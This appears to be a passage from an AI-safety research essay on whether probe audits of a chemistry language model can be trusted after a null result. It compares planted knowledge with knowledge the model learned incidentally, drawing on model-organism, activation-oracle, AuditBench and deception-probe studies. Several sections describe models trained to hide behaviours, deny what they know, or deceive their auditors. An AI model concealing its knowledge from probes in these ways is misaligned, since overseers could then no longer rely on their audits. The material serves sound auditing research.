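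How a model learned a fact could matter even when the fact is the same. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) showed that a model can infer a fact that no training document states. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five places identified only by labels such as "City 50337". Each place appeared in 5,045 examples, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked for the real name of a place, the model gave the correct city 56% of the time on average. It also assigned an average probability of 57% to the correct local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

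A model can also combine hints that each carry almost no information. In another task, Treutlein and colleagues trained models on the results of coin flips. One coin landed heads 70% of the time and another 80%, and it takes at least 122 flips to tell them apart with 90% confidence. The models weren't accurate in absolute terms, but those trained on the 80% coin gave more probability to 80%. The researchers could use these probabilities to tell which coin a model was trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

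The chemistry case is harder. GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris and only had to connect a new name to it, but a model trained on chemistry may have no concept of a person's expectations. Laboratory notes also lack a label like "City 50337" that would link the hints. When Treutlein and colleagues removed such labels in a task about arithmetic functions, GPT-3.5 performed poorly, though still better than the baseline. In 2024, they thought current models were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety. However, their larger model did better than the smaller one on all four tasks they gave to both.

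*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) reports that models recalled individual facts with 97% accuracy but failed at questions that joined two of them, such as when a person's closest friend was born, if they had to answer without intermediate steps. Training on examples that combined facts helped with new questions about the same people, but never with questions about people who had not appeared in such examples. A chemistry model might likewise store many hints about an experimenter without combining them into an expectation. It would then lack the representation that the auditors are looking for. This possibility is a reason to lower the prior that the representation exists, but it doesn't affect the probe's sensitivity.

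If a model does combine the hints, a probe designed for explicit statements may read the wrong direction in its activations. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated some of these tasks with the open model Gemma 3 12B. They trained a small set of extra weights in one layer and found that the effect on every token was close to adding a multiple of one fixed vector to the activations. Training such a vector directly, with no other change to the model, also let the model describe a hidden function after seeing only its inputs and outputs.

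Wang and colleagues then computed the vector one would expect from explicit mentions by averaging the activations for many uses of the real name, such as "divide_by_four", and subtracting the activations for the code name. A simple linear probe uses a similar difference of averages. The learned vector had very low similarity to the computed one, and was no closer to the vector for its own function than to those for other functions. Retraining with a different random seed produced another direction. A probe fitted to explicit mentions could therefore miss the same concept when the model had inferred it from examples.

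This is a warning about the chemistry probe, but it doesn't show that the probe would fail. Wang and colleagues compared the vectors at the point where they entered the model, and both kinds improved the model's answers when added in early layers. They suspect that the learned vectors activate concepts the model already has. If so, a probe in a later layer, which they didn't test, might find the usual representation again.

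### Late planting and different encodings

Thorburn Burns, Danzer and Townshend (2002) point out in *Use of the terms "recovery" and "apparent recovery" in analytical procedures* that a spike tests only the steps of a chemical procedure that come after it is added. If a laboratory loses half the pesticide while grinding the sample and adds the spike afterwards, the spike won't reveal the loss. Auditors who plant documents in a finished model have the same problem. They test whether the probe can read knowledge added at the end, but not how months of training affected hints the model saw early on.

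Planting knowledge late in training may make it easier to detect, as the experiments with inserted texts suggested, but it could also make it harder. A concept that was useful throughout training may have become part of how the model processes every note, and a probe might detect it more easily than something added in the last few thousand steps.

How well planting works also depends on what the original model already knows. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, a fine-tuned model learned all of the medical terms it partly knew beforehand, but only 60% of the others. If the chemistry model has a weak idea of experimenters' expectations, planted documents may strengthen it quickly and produce copies in which the knowledge is easy to detect. The auditors would then measure high sensitivity in the very case where the original has faint knowledge that the probe might miss.

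*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why knowledge from early training can remain hidden. In its simplified setting, fine-tuning makes stored facts available by teaching the network to connect a question format with the kinds of phrasing in which those facts first appeared. If fine-tuning covers too few kinds of phrasing, the network still stores the facts but can't produce them. A behavioural check would give such a network a low score, so the auditors would underestimate how much it stores.

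A model can recall facts well even when it represents them less linearly, as OLMo-7B did with stars and their constellations. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, compared recall with linear probe scores for 70 kinds of fact, such as which continent a place is on, in 11 language models. Recall and probe scores tended to rise together, but one was a poor substitute for the other.

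Mehri and Schütze tested what this difference means for behaviour by assigning an arbitrary animal to each answer, for example "crab" to Europe and "zebra" to Asia. They taught the model that Paris goes with the crab, then tested whether it also matched Munich with the crab, which it could do only by using what it already knew about continents. Across the kinds of fact, success on this test correlated more strongly with the probe's score (0.87 to 0.92) than with the model's recall (0.63 to 0.74).

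This result is partly reassuring. A model will probably have trouble building on knowledge that a linear probe can't read, so the knowledge that the chemistry probe misses may be less useful to the model. But recall still predicted success among kinds of fact that were equally easy to read, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.58. And a model could do harm just by recalling which results please a particular chemist.

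### Inputs that bring out the knowledge

The auditors can choose inputs that suit the documents they planted, but they don't know which inputs would bring out whatever the original learned. Suppose 60% of their 400 held-out notes bring out the representation in the planted copies, and the groups are one unit of spread apart in those notes. By Hai and Li's purity law, the best possible probe would detect almost every copy. If the original has an equally clear representation but only 10% of the same notes bring it out, that probe would detect it about a quarter of the time.

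Probes can also fail when the form of the input changes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's Gemini models perform poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations. If the planted stories and the audit notes are all one paragraph long, the measured sensitivity may not apply to a representation that the original model forms only after processing a whole laboratory notebook.

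The auditors can estimate part of this risk without knowing what the original learned. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) recommends listing the kinds of conversation in which a concept can appear, generating examples of each, and measuring how well a probe trained on one kind works on the others. In its experiments, this measure correctly ranked three concepts by how much synthetic data their probes needed. The chemistry auditors could write failure reports, orders for materials and plans for the next week, then test whether a probe trained on one kind works on the others. If it doesn't, they have little reason to trust the probe on kinds of note they didn't think of.

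### Does a dose of documents make sense for self models?

A model may acquire part of its self-model from how developers train it, regardless of how many documents about AI it reads. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) tested whether models recognise their own text. They measured entropy, which is low when a model is confident about the next token and high when it spreads its probability over many. Chat models were more confident when they continued their own answers than other models' answers to the same questions.

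To find out where this effect comes from, Asvin G. and Lindsey tested OLMo-3 32B after each stage of its training. After pretraining, the model showed no sign of recognising its own text. The effect appeared after supervised fine-tuning, but only when the text was in the assistant's part of a conversation. Training on preferences between answers extended the effect to other positions, and reinforcement learning strengthened it. Among chat models, the effect was close to zero at about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

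The number of documents about AI is therefore a poor measure of dose for self-recognition. Auditors who planted 1,000 articles about language models would measure how well their probe detects facts about AI, which is the weak grade of self model. Even a perfect detection rate on those copies would be no evidence that the probe can detect self-recognition. A better plant would be a copy fine-tuned to answer questions in a fixed role. The auditors could then measure the dose by comparing the copy's entropy on its own text with its entropy on other text. This may not work if the chemistry model is small and has only been pretrained, but then the prior for self-recognition should also be low.

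Models can also learn to describe their own behaviour without reading any description of it. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained on examples of insecure code later said that the code it writes is insecure. The dose there would be the number of behaviour examples, and planting statements about the model would be a different way to give it the same knowledge.

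One form of self-recognition may not stand in for another either. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer, and it often answered correctly. They then reversed its verdict by altering its internal record of the question. The part of the alteration along the directions linked to entropy and surprise had no effect, while the rest reversed the verdict by itself. Auditors who planted the ability to report that someone else had begun an answer would therefore be testing a different mechanism from the one that makes a model more confident in its own text.

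The chat model represented entropy and surprise along almost entirely different directions when it read its own answers than when another model's answers replaced them in the same conversation. A probe that auditors fit to text from other sources could therefore fail on text the model had just written.

### A share of knowledge that no plant reveals

Any of these differences could make incidental knowledge invisible to a probe that works well on plants. Let q be the probability that incidental knowledge, if the model has it, takes a form that the probe never detects. With probability 1 − q it behaves like planted knowledge, which the probe misses at rate m. The overall miss rate is then

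q + (1 − q)m

This is the same as Barwick and Ellison's correction with Rrep = 1 − q. The formula also covers incidental knowledge that is merely harder to detect. If the probe detects it half as often as planted knowledge, half of it counts as invisible.

Suppose q is 20% and the probe misses 5% of plants. The overall miss rate is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 24%. With 5% false alarms, a null result lowers a 50% prior that the model has the knowledge to only about 20%, compared with 5% if the assumption held exactly. Even if the probe never missed a plant, the miss rate would still be 20%, and the probability that the model has the knowledge would be about 17% after a null result.

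The table shows that adding more plants of the same kind can help only a little. It assumes a 50% prior, a 5% false alarm rate and the average miss rate from copies that the probe detected every time.

| Invisible share q | 30 copies | 300 copies | Unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.2% | 0.35% | 0% |
| 5% | 7.7% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 19% | 18% | 17% |
| 50% | 35% | 35% | 34% |

Going from 30 copies to 300 removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt if q is zero, but less than a tenth if q is 20%. With 30 copies, the auditors could lower a 50% prior to 5% only if they were confident that q is below 2%.

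The null result also raises the probability that the representation, if present, has an invisible form. With q at 20% and m at 5%, that probability becomes 0.20/0.24, or 83%. The auditors should therefore pay for a different kind of probe or input next, because repeating the same search can find the representation only in the other 17% of cases.

### How large is the invisible share?

The auditors could ask people who study model internals to estimate q. It may help to ask separately about differences in content, route, training stage, encoding and inputs. Suppose the experts give each difference a 5% chance of hiding the knowledge. If the five are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Without independence, it could range from 5% if they always occur together to 25% if they never do. Several small risks can therefore add up to serious doubt about the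 whole assumption. These estimates are hard to trust, since experts seldom find out whether a model had knowledge that a probe missed.

The auditors could also assume the worst, but an unrestricted worst case makes the audit useless. If q is 100%, the probe misses every model with incidental knowledge, and a null result moves a 50% prior to 51%. As with the prior, the auditors can instead work backwards to the largest q at which their conclusion still holds. With a 50% prior, a 5% miss rate on plants and a 5% false alarm rate, the probability of presence is at most 20% if q is below about 20%, and at most 10% if q is below 6%.

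Only differences between planting recipes provide data on q. In a hierarchical model, each recipe's miss rate is drawn from a common distribution, as each copy's was in the beta-binomial model. The auditors then treat the miss rate for incidental knowledge as one more draw from that distribution. Chemists do something similar when recovery differs between foods. Eurachem/CITAC suggests adding the spread between sample types as a separate source of uncertainty, and Thompson and colleagues recommend testing at least ten different types.

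Suppose the chemistry auditors train 300 copies, 30 from each of ten recipes. For simplicity, treat each recipe as either visible or invisible to the probe, and assume at the start that every proportion of invisible recipes is equally likely. If the probe detects the plants from all ten recipes, the expected chance that the next recipe is invisible is 1/12, or 8.3%, and a null result lowers the probability that the knowledge is present from 50% to about 8%. If one of the ten recipes is invisible, the expected chance for the next is 2/12, and a null result lowers the probability to about 15%. An auditor who had made all 300 copies with a single recipe and ignored variation between recipes would have reported 0.35%.

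The hierarchical model rests on an assumption of its own, which is that incidental knowledge resembles a random choice from the auditors' recipes. If they wrote ten versions of a story about a hopeful chemist, they have sampled only a small corner of the ways a model could learn about people. Let w be the probability that incidental knowledge is unlike all the recipes and invisible to the probe, and let r be the expected share of invisible recipes. Then

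q = w + (1 − w)r

If w is 10% and there are ten visible recipes, q is 17.5%, and the probability that the knowledge is present after a null result is about 16%. Adding more recipes of the same general sort reduces r but does not change w. Deliberate concealment would violate the assumption, because a model that hid its knowledge from probes would be unlike any copy that did not.

The value of w has to come from judgement, so the auditors still need experts, though for a narrower question. They can make that question easier by choosing recipes that differ in the ways most likely to matter. A recipe that contains only choices, with no words about expectations, reduces the doubt more than ten more stories would, and so does one that spreads its hints throughout a model's training. If the probe misses plants made with these recipes, the auditors can use its miss rate on them as a cautious estimate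 for the original, provided that the copies learned what the hints implied.

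## Do planted and incidental knowledge look alike inside trained models?

Auditors estimate q, the share of incidental knowledge that their probe never detects, largely by judgement, but experiments on planted models can inform the estimate. Researchers have planted the same behaviour in several ways and measured how easily auditing methods find it. They have also compared planted facts with facts a model learned in its original training. On balance, the results suggest that common planting recipes make knowledge easier to find than ordinary training does, so the sensitivity auditors measure on such plants is probably higher than their probe's sensitivity to incidental knowledge.

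### Traces of the planting in unrelated text

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have some property. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 of them, built on seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Twenty had been trained on synthetic documents and believed false facts, such as that cakes should bake at 450 degrees Fahrenheit. Six had learned to give bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports. Another six gave hints about a secret word, and one had learned to like cats from training on sequences of numbers.

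Minder and colleagues ran 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through each model before and after the planting. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's average activations from the planted model's. The differences revealed the planted property even though the text was unrelated to it. When they translated the differences into words, 20% to 80% of the top words were relevant to the planted subject, depending on the model. They also added the differences to the activations while a model was writing. With this addition, a model with the cake facts produced something like a recipe when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

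They then gave these results to an AI agent, which had to work out what the extra training was for. With five prompts to test its guesses, the agent identified the broad subject for 91% of the models and many of the details for 30%. Without any prompts, it still identified the subject for 82%. Even with 50 prompts, the best agent without the activation differences identified the subject for only 39% and many of the details for 1%.

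Broader training left much weaker traces. Minder and colleagues found little or nothing after ordinary chat training, and partial traces after training on a moderately narrow subject. They also compared some planted chat models with versions from before any chat training. The agent did about as well as it had earlier, so the small amount of planted training had masked any trace the chat training left.

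*Narrow finetuning is different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025) gives a general reason to expect such side effects. Training on a narrow dataset penalises the model's mistakes only on that dataset's subject, so its behaviour on everything else can drift.

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces more specifically to overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents slightly better by representing cakes regardless of the input. This would make its predictions worse on other subjects, but the fine-tuning data contains no other subjects.

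To test this explanation, they removed the trace and measured how well the model then predicted text. Let δ be the average activation difference, h₀ the original model's activations at some token and h₁ the planted model's. They replaced h₁ with

P · h₀ + (I − P) · h₁, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

The matrix P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along δ. The edited activations therefore match the original model in that direction and the planted model in every other. The edit made all three models worse at predicting the planted documents, so the trace had been useful there. It made Qwen and Llama better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the trace was overfitting. It made Gemma slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but edits along other directions had a similar effect.

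The trace may matter less for the chemistry audit than one would expect from the 91% figure. If it adds the same vector v to the activations for every note, each probe score w · z changes by the same amount, w · v, so the ranking of hopeful and doubtful notes, and therefore the AUC, stays the same. The auditors also have no version of the original model from before it learned about experimenters, so they can't compute such a difference for it. But overfitting could still inflate the sensitivity they measure. A copy trained mostly on stories about experimenters' expectations might represent expectations more strongly in every note than a model whose training data contained only occasional hints, which would push the hopeful and doubtful notes further apart.

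### The same behaviour, planted in different ways

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples, including yes-or-no questions about a text and exercises in predicting the words before or after the recorded activations. To ask a question about an activation vector v, they add it to the oracle's own activations h at a placeholder token:

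h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives the inserted vector the same length as h, whichever layer the vector came from. The oracles recovered information that fine-tuning had put into models, even though the oracles were not trained on activations from fine-tuned models. They named the secret word in the hinting game 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations.

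*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle might only reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. This is less of a concern when the text contains no clue to the answer.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much detection depends on the planting recipe, using oracles and three other methods. They planted three harmless behaviours in models with about 1 billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. Because a model that shows a behaviour often may be easier to catch regardless of its internals, they adjusted the learning rate and amount of training until the model versions with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often, in most cases within six percentage points of a reference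 version.

Some versions learned the behaviour from synthetic documents, some from example conversations, and some from pairs of a better and a worse answer, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Researchers usually add such training after the developer has finished the model. In what they call integrated training, Szablewski and colleagues instead repeated a stage of the model's original training with part of the data altered, so the model learned the behaviour along with everything else at that stage. They also trained clean models of a different make to imitate the planted models' answers, which is called distillation.

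This produced 61 trained models and 96 students. The prompts they used with the oracles did not trigger the planted behaviours, so reconstructing the text would not have helped. The oracles' average accuracies were:

| How the model acquired the behaviour | Behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all recipes | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO | 10.8% |
| Distillation, all trained teachers | 16.3% |
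| Distillation from teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distillation from teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from teachers given DPO afterwards | 6.0% |
| Distillation from integrated DPO teachers | 4.8% |

The integrated version was the hardest or second hardest to read for essentially every behaviour and model, both with the oracles and with a method that altered activations during writing. Another method gave one exception, the Italian food preference.

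These results are a serious warning for the chemistry auditors, because integrated training resembles incidental learning more closely than the usual recipes do. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual plants may be easy to detect partly because their training data have an unnatural style, which a student model doesn't inherit because it learns only from the teacher's normal answers. They also expect plants made even earlier in training to be harder to detect, but they altered only one late training stage.

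Changing only the training data could also affect detection. When the submarine models were retrained on AI-generated examples and the rate of the behaviour was matched again, the behaviour was generally harder to detect with three methods than in models trained on examples from existing sources. Synthetic data therefore don't always make a planted behaviour easier to find.

By contrast, changing the order of the training data barely affected the results in the cake models. This is some evidence that copies made with one recipe are highly correlated. But the cake behaviour was hard to detect under most recipes, so the scores had little room to vary.

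### Does mixing in unrelated data help?

If overfitting makes planted knowledge too easy to read, adding other subjects to the training data should make it more realistic. Minder and colleagues tested this with 40,000 planted documents and up to 80,000 pieces of ordinary web text. Adding just one piece of web text for every ten planted documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded the level for identifying the broad subject.

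Szablewski and colleagues also used equal amounts but got inconsistent results. In eight comparisons, mixing substantially lowered the oracles' accuracy in two, substantially raised it in two, and left it about the same in four. Among the students, mixing lowered accuracy by an average of 17.4 percentage points when the teacher had learned from conversations, but raised it by 9.8 points when the teacher had learned from documents.

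The results may disagree partly because mixing can weaken the planted knowledge itself. Minder and colleagues found that belief in the false facts fell along with the trace in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Szablewski and colleagues compensated by matching how often the behaviour appeared, so their comparison better separates readability from strength. Weakened knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because two other models in Minder and colleagues' study lost most of the trace while their belief fell much less.

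The two studies also used different instruments. The earlier study looked for a constant shift in activations, which unrelated data should reduce if the overfitting account is right. The later study used an oracle, which may also read other information. When it used a method closer to the earlier study's, mixed versions did tend to be harder to read, although many of the scores were too low to interpret.

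Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, also give different advice from the two groups. They planted biases in medical models, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. Adding general chat data made the models' written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's in all six comparisons, because the models picked up the style of the chat data. Bullet lists appeared in 11.1% of their reasoning, compared with 1.5% of the original's. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against adding chat data without some other reason, whereas Minder and colleagues advise mixing in as much unrelated data as possible.

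The medical models showed almost no readable trace in their activations, even without mixing. Their training data included matched cases without the trigger, in which the model had to give the ordinary answer. A constant representation of the bias would not have helped with those cases, which may be why none appeared. The chemistry auditors could likewise include notes in which an experimenter's expectations make no difference to what follows.

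The chemistry copies' training data is already much more diluted than that of the models in these experiments. In the example, a thousand planted documents make up only 0.1% of a copy's training data, and the rest is the same kind of chemistry data the original model was trained on. This should reduce overfitting to a single subject, but it doesn't make the planted documents resemble the hints in real laboratory notes.

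### Larger models that hide what they learned

*AuditBench* uses a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. It contains 56 versions of the model, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. It varies the methods because some make models systematically easier to audit, and nobody knows which comes closest to how hard future AI systems will be to audit.

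An AI agent identified the behaviour in 51.3% of attempts when the models had learned it from documents and then received the milder training against confession, but in 22.2% when they had learned it from conversations and received the tougher training. Tools that read or altered activations raised the agent's success rate on the easier group from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models with the tougher training.

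Testing a tool only on models trained with a single recipe could therefore make it look far better than it is. In one model trained on documents, the agent found a hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts without special tools and in 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. But on the hardest group of models as a whole, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

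These figures are weak evidence about probe sensitivity. They average over 13 sets of tools, most of which work by prompting the model, and the agent can fail even when a tool gives it the right clue. The models behind the 51.3% and 22.2% figures also differ in both their planting and their training against confession. Unlike the smaller study, *AuditBench* didn't match how strongly the models showed their behaviours, so the behaviours may have been planted more weakly in the harder models. The chemistry model probably has no training against confession, but its knowledge could still be hard to find if, as the study also suggests, behaviours that arise diffusely are less readable than ones researchers planted explicitly.

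### Planted facts and genuine facts

The evidence from ordinary linear probes is more reassuring. *Believe It or Not* fitted probes to separate true from false answers to 200 general-knowledge questions, then applied them to false facts planted through synthetic documents. The probes usually classified the planted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. The main exceptions were absurd claims, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

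The researchers used a stricter test to look for any linear difference between planted falsehoods and true statements. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a model with 8 billion parameters and added 20 unplanted facts. They tested a probe on each fact after fitting it to statements about the other 59. The probe caught most of the planted false facts but missed the most plausible ones, including every fact about events after the model's training data ended and three of five about earlier events.

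For the more plausible facts, planting seems to have produced something close to ordinary knowledge. But the probe's failure to tell planted facts from genuine ones is itself a null result, and the probe had only 59 subjects to learn from. Its success with less plausible facts is a positive control, though the difference there may have been much larger. Even if planted and genuine facts are represented along the same direction, one kind may be represented more strongly than the other.

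Because the test included planted true facts, the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising signs of planting. When the researchers left those facts out, the probe caught more of the false facts about earlier events, so planting probably did leave recognisable signs. One of these signs may come from vocabulary, since the synthetic documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web text and the probe appeared to respond to how normal a statement sounded.

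This is a problem for the chemistry auditors, because their probe is meant to detect what an experimenter expected. If an AI writes the planted documents and overuses words such as "unexpectedly", the copies could learn a stronger representation of surprise than they would from real notes. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) found a similar quirk. The name Elena Rodriguez recurred across models trained on four unrelated subjects, and the paper traced this to the AI-written training data. If one AI writes all the chemistry documents, the probe might partly be detecting that AI's writing habits.

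Planting knowledge late in training can leave a detectable sign of recency. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of invented names, one after another. Linear probes could then distinguish names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for names the probes hadn't seen. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, where chance is 50%. The researchers tested only fine-tuning, on models with at most 8 billion parameters, so it isn't clear that knowledge from early in a model's original training would differ from later knowledge in the same way. This sign is one more way in which a late plant differs from knowledge acquired throughout training, though it doesn't necessarily make planted knowledge easier for the chemistry probe to find.

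Making documents more realistic may not solve these problems for auditors. In *Believe It or Not*, realism did little to make a model believe a planted fact. The researchers started with poor documents that contradicted one another, stated the facts vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents consistent and direct strengthened belief considerably, since a model learns a claim more easily when every document supports it. Making them look realistic helped much less.

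But the experiment measured how strongly the model believed the facts, not how closely its representations resembled those of genuine knowledge. An auditor who cared only about planting facts successfully would write hundreds of consistent, explicit documents. Laboratory notes give scattered and sometimes contradictory hints about what experimenters expected, so the most reliable way to plant knowledge may be among the least representative of how models learn things incidentally.

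### How far might measured sensitivity be too high?

Suppose the chemistry probe has as much more trouble with incidental knowledge than with planted knowledge as the oracles had with the students than with the trained models. The oracles' accuracy was 41.1% on the trained models and 16.3% on the students, or about 40% as high. If the probe's 95% sensitivity falls in the same proportion, it becomes 38%, and a null result lowers a 50% prior that the model has the knowledge only to 40%. If the odds of detection fall by the same factor as in the oracle experiment instead, sensitivity becomes 84%, and a null result lowers the prior to 14%. If planted and incidental knowledge are equally easy to detect, a null result lowers the prior to 5%.

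The oracle experiment doesn't show which calculation is right, or whether the comparison holds for a linear probe. An oracle has to reveal an unknown behaviour, whereas the chemistry probe looks for one specified difference between labelled notes. The probe's task is easier, and the planting recipe may matter less for it.

The oracles' accuracy on the Italian food preference varied greatly between recipes when they could use the original model as a reference, but was roughly the same for every recipe when they couldn't. The chemistry probe also works without a reference model, so the largest differences in the study may not apply to it. But Szablewski and colleagues found that the methods generally performed worse without a reference, so their best results are a poor guide to what auditors could achieve on the original chemistry model.

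Some planted behaviours may even be too hard to read because the training damaged the model, which would lead auditors to underestimate sensitivity. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the small models and found that one method, which translates activations into likely next words, worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Among the medical models, those with a planted racial bias revealed more of it when they had kept more medical knowledge, but those with a planted gender bias revealed less when they had kept more of their ability to chat. All these results are correlations, so damage to the models may not be the cause.

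Probes for deception offer a loose analogy. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that probes trained on spontaneous deception worked almost perfectly on instructed deception, while probes trained on instructed deception did less well on spontaneous deception. If planted knowledge is like instructed deception, a probe fitted to planted knowledge may do less well on the original model's incidental knowledge, so auditors shouldn't apply it unchanged. They can reduce this risk by refitting the probe to the original model's own activations on labelled notes.

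*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives reason for caution about this kind of difference. An apparent contrast between instructed deception and deception learned through rewards did not recur in pairs of similarly behaving models from other families. Probes fitted only to contexts without deception almost always ranked false statements above true ones, but probes fitted to contexts with and without deception ranked them perfectly, even in a model that had learned to deceive through rewards. The model still contained the information, and the first probes failed because of the examples they were fitted to.

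The evidence as a whole is another reason not to calibrate on a single recipe, but auditors can't derive a correction factor from it. The best-matched comparison used models with about 1 billion parameters, and nearly all the planted properties were behaviours or false facts. Some of the models that Karvonen and colleagues tested came closest to having a model of a human. They had learned the user's gender from the pattern of their training conversations and denied knowing it. Even those represented one fixed fact about a user, whereas the chemistry model would have to represent what different experimenters expected.

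### A direct test with chess models

A direct test would start with knowledge a model acquired incidentally, plant the same knowledge in similar models, and compare how often a probe detects the incidental and planted versions at equal strength. The skill of chess players is a good candidate because Karvonen's chess models learned about it from moves alone and are small enough for researchers to train many.

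Researchers would train one group of models on games between players of all levels. They could stop training some of these models early, or include fewer games by very strong and very weak players, to get models that have learned only a little about skill. They would train a second group on games between players within a narrow range of ratings, so that there was little about skill to learn. The probe should do no better on the second group than on a network with random weights.

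They would then plant knowledge of skill in the second group, using several recipes:

- **Stated ratings.** Each training game ends with the players' ratings. They have to come after the moves, because OpenAI's canary experiments suggest that a model will simply copy an answer it has already seen.
- **Written commentary.** AI-written comments describe which player is stronger and why, much as the chemistry documents describe what an experimenter expected.
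- **Late examples.** The researchers add unlabelled games between players of all levels at the end of training. This is the same evidence that the first group saw, so it tests the effect of timing.
- **Distillation.** The models learn to predict games played by a model that already represents skill.

Next, the researchers would need to measure the strength of the knowledge without using the probe. They could write two histories that lead to the same position. In the careless one, a player leaves the queen where the opponent could take it, the opponent fails to notice, and both players then move their pieces back. In the careful one, the queen goes to a safe square and returns. A model that keeps track of skill should expect better play after the careful history, so its strength could be

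strength = P(best move | careful history) − P(best move | careless history)

The position and the number of moves are the same in both cases, so the difference has to come from what the model inferred from the earlier play. Before planting, the researchers should average this difference over many positions and check that it is close to zero in the second group.

They could then match planted and incidental models on this measure, as Szablewski and colleagues matched the rates of their behaviours. The amount of training is one way to adjust strength. Another comes from Wang and colleagues, who averaged a planted model's weights W₁ with the original's weights W₀:

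W = (1 − a) · W₀ + a · W₁

In one of their medical models, the planted bias was about as common at a = 0.8 as at a = 1, but fell below their threshold at 0.6 and lower. The chess researchers could use such averages to fill gaps between strengths, but should report them separately because averaged weights may store knowledge differently from trained ones.

The comparison should cover several strengths, because if the probe detects everything at high strength, the two groups will look alike there even if they differ at lower strengths. At each strength, dividing the probe's sensitivity to incidental knowledge by its sensitivity to planted knowledge gives an estimate of Rrep, which chemists use to measure how well spiked samples represent real ones. If the true sensitivities were 95% for planted knowledge and 76% for incidental knowledge, about 40 independently trained models in each group would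 give an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level. Showing that the difference is small would take more models. If both sensitivities were really 95%, researchers would need about 65 in each group for the same chance of ruling out an Rrep below 0.9. They could reduce the number of models they need to train by comparing the probe's scores directly, since a score contains more information than whether the probe detected the knowledge.

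A good result for chess skill would not settle the chemistry case, because skill affects nearly every move in a game, whereas an experimenter's expectations may show up in only a few notes. Researchers could match the chemistry case more closely by repeating the test with a trait that appears only occasionally, such as whether a player is running out of time. If the game records include clock times, researchers would know when a player was under pressure, but a model trained only on the moves would have to infer it from a few hurried mistakes.

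## How should an audit be designed so that a null can be read?

Auditors may have to judge a model before anyone has run an experiment like the one with chess models. They can still settle most of the factors that determine what a null result means before they probe the model. The most useful examples come from audits for benchmark contamination, which check whether a language model saw a test's questions during training. Researchers have planted questions in training data and measured how often their audits found them.

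### How many items does an audit need?

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, consider a benchmark of which a model has seen an unknown share α. The audit gives each item a score, such as how well the model predicts its text. The efficacy of the score is

e = |average for seen items − average for clean items| / standard deviation for clean items

Auditors can measure e in advance, on items they know the model has or hasn't seen. If the model saw a share α of the m audited items, their average score shifts by αe standard deviations. The average of m clean items varies by chance with a standard error of 1/√m standard deviations. For a test with a given false-alarm rate and power, the shift has to equal z₁ + z₂ standard errors, so

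m ≈ ((z₁ + z₂) / (αe))²

With a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, z₁ + z₂ is about 2.486. If the share α is 10% and the efficacy e is 0.5, the audit needs about 2,470 items, which is more than many benchmarks have. With 1,000 items and the same efficacy, the smallest share the audit could reliably detect is about 16%.

This assumes that the auditors know the average for clean items exactly. If they estimate it from n₀ clean items, the effective sample size is mn₀/(m + n₀), which is always less than n₀. An audit with only 250 clean items could therefore never reach 2,470, however many suspect items it tested. An audit with equal groups would need about 4,940 items in each, or about 9,900 in total, which is close to the 10,400 notes that Hai and Li's purity formula gives for the same numbers.

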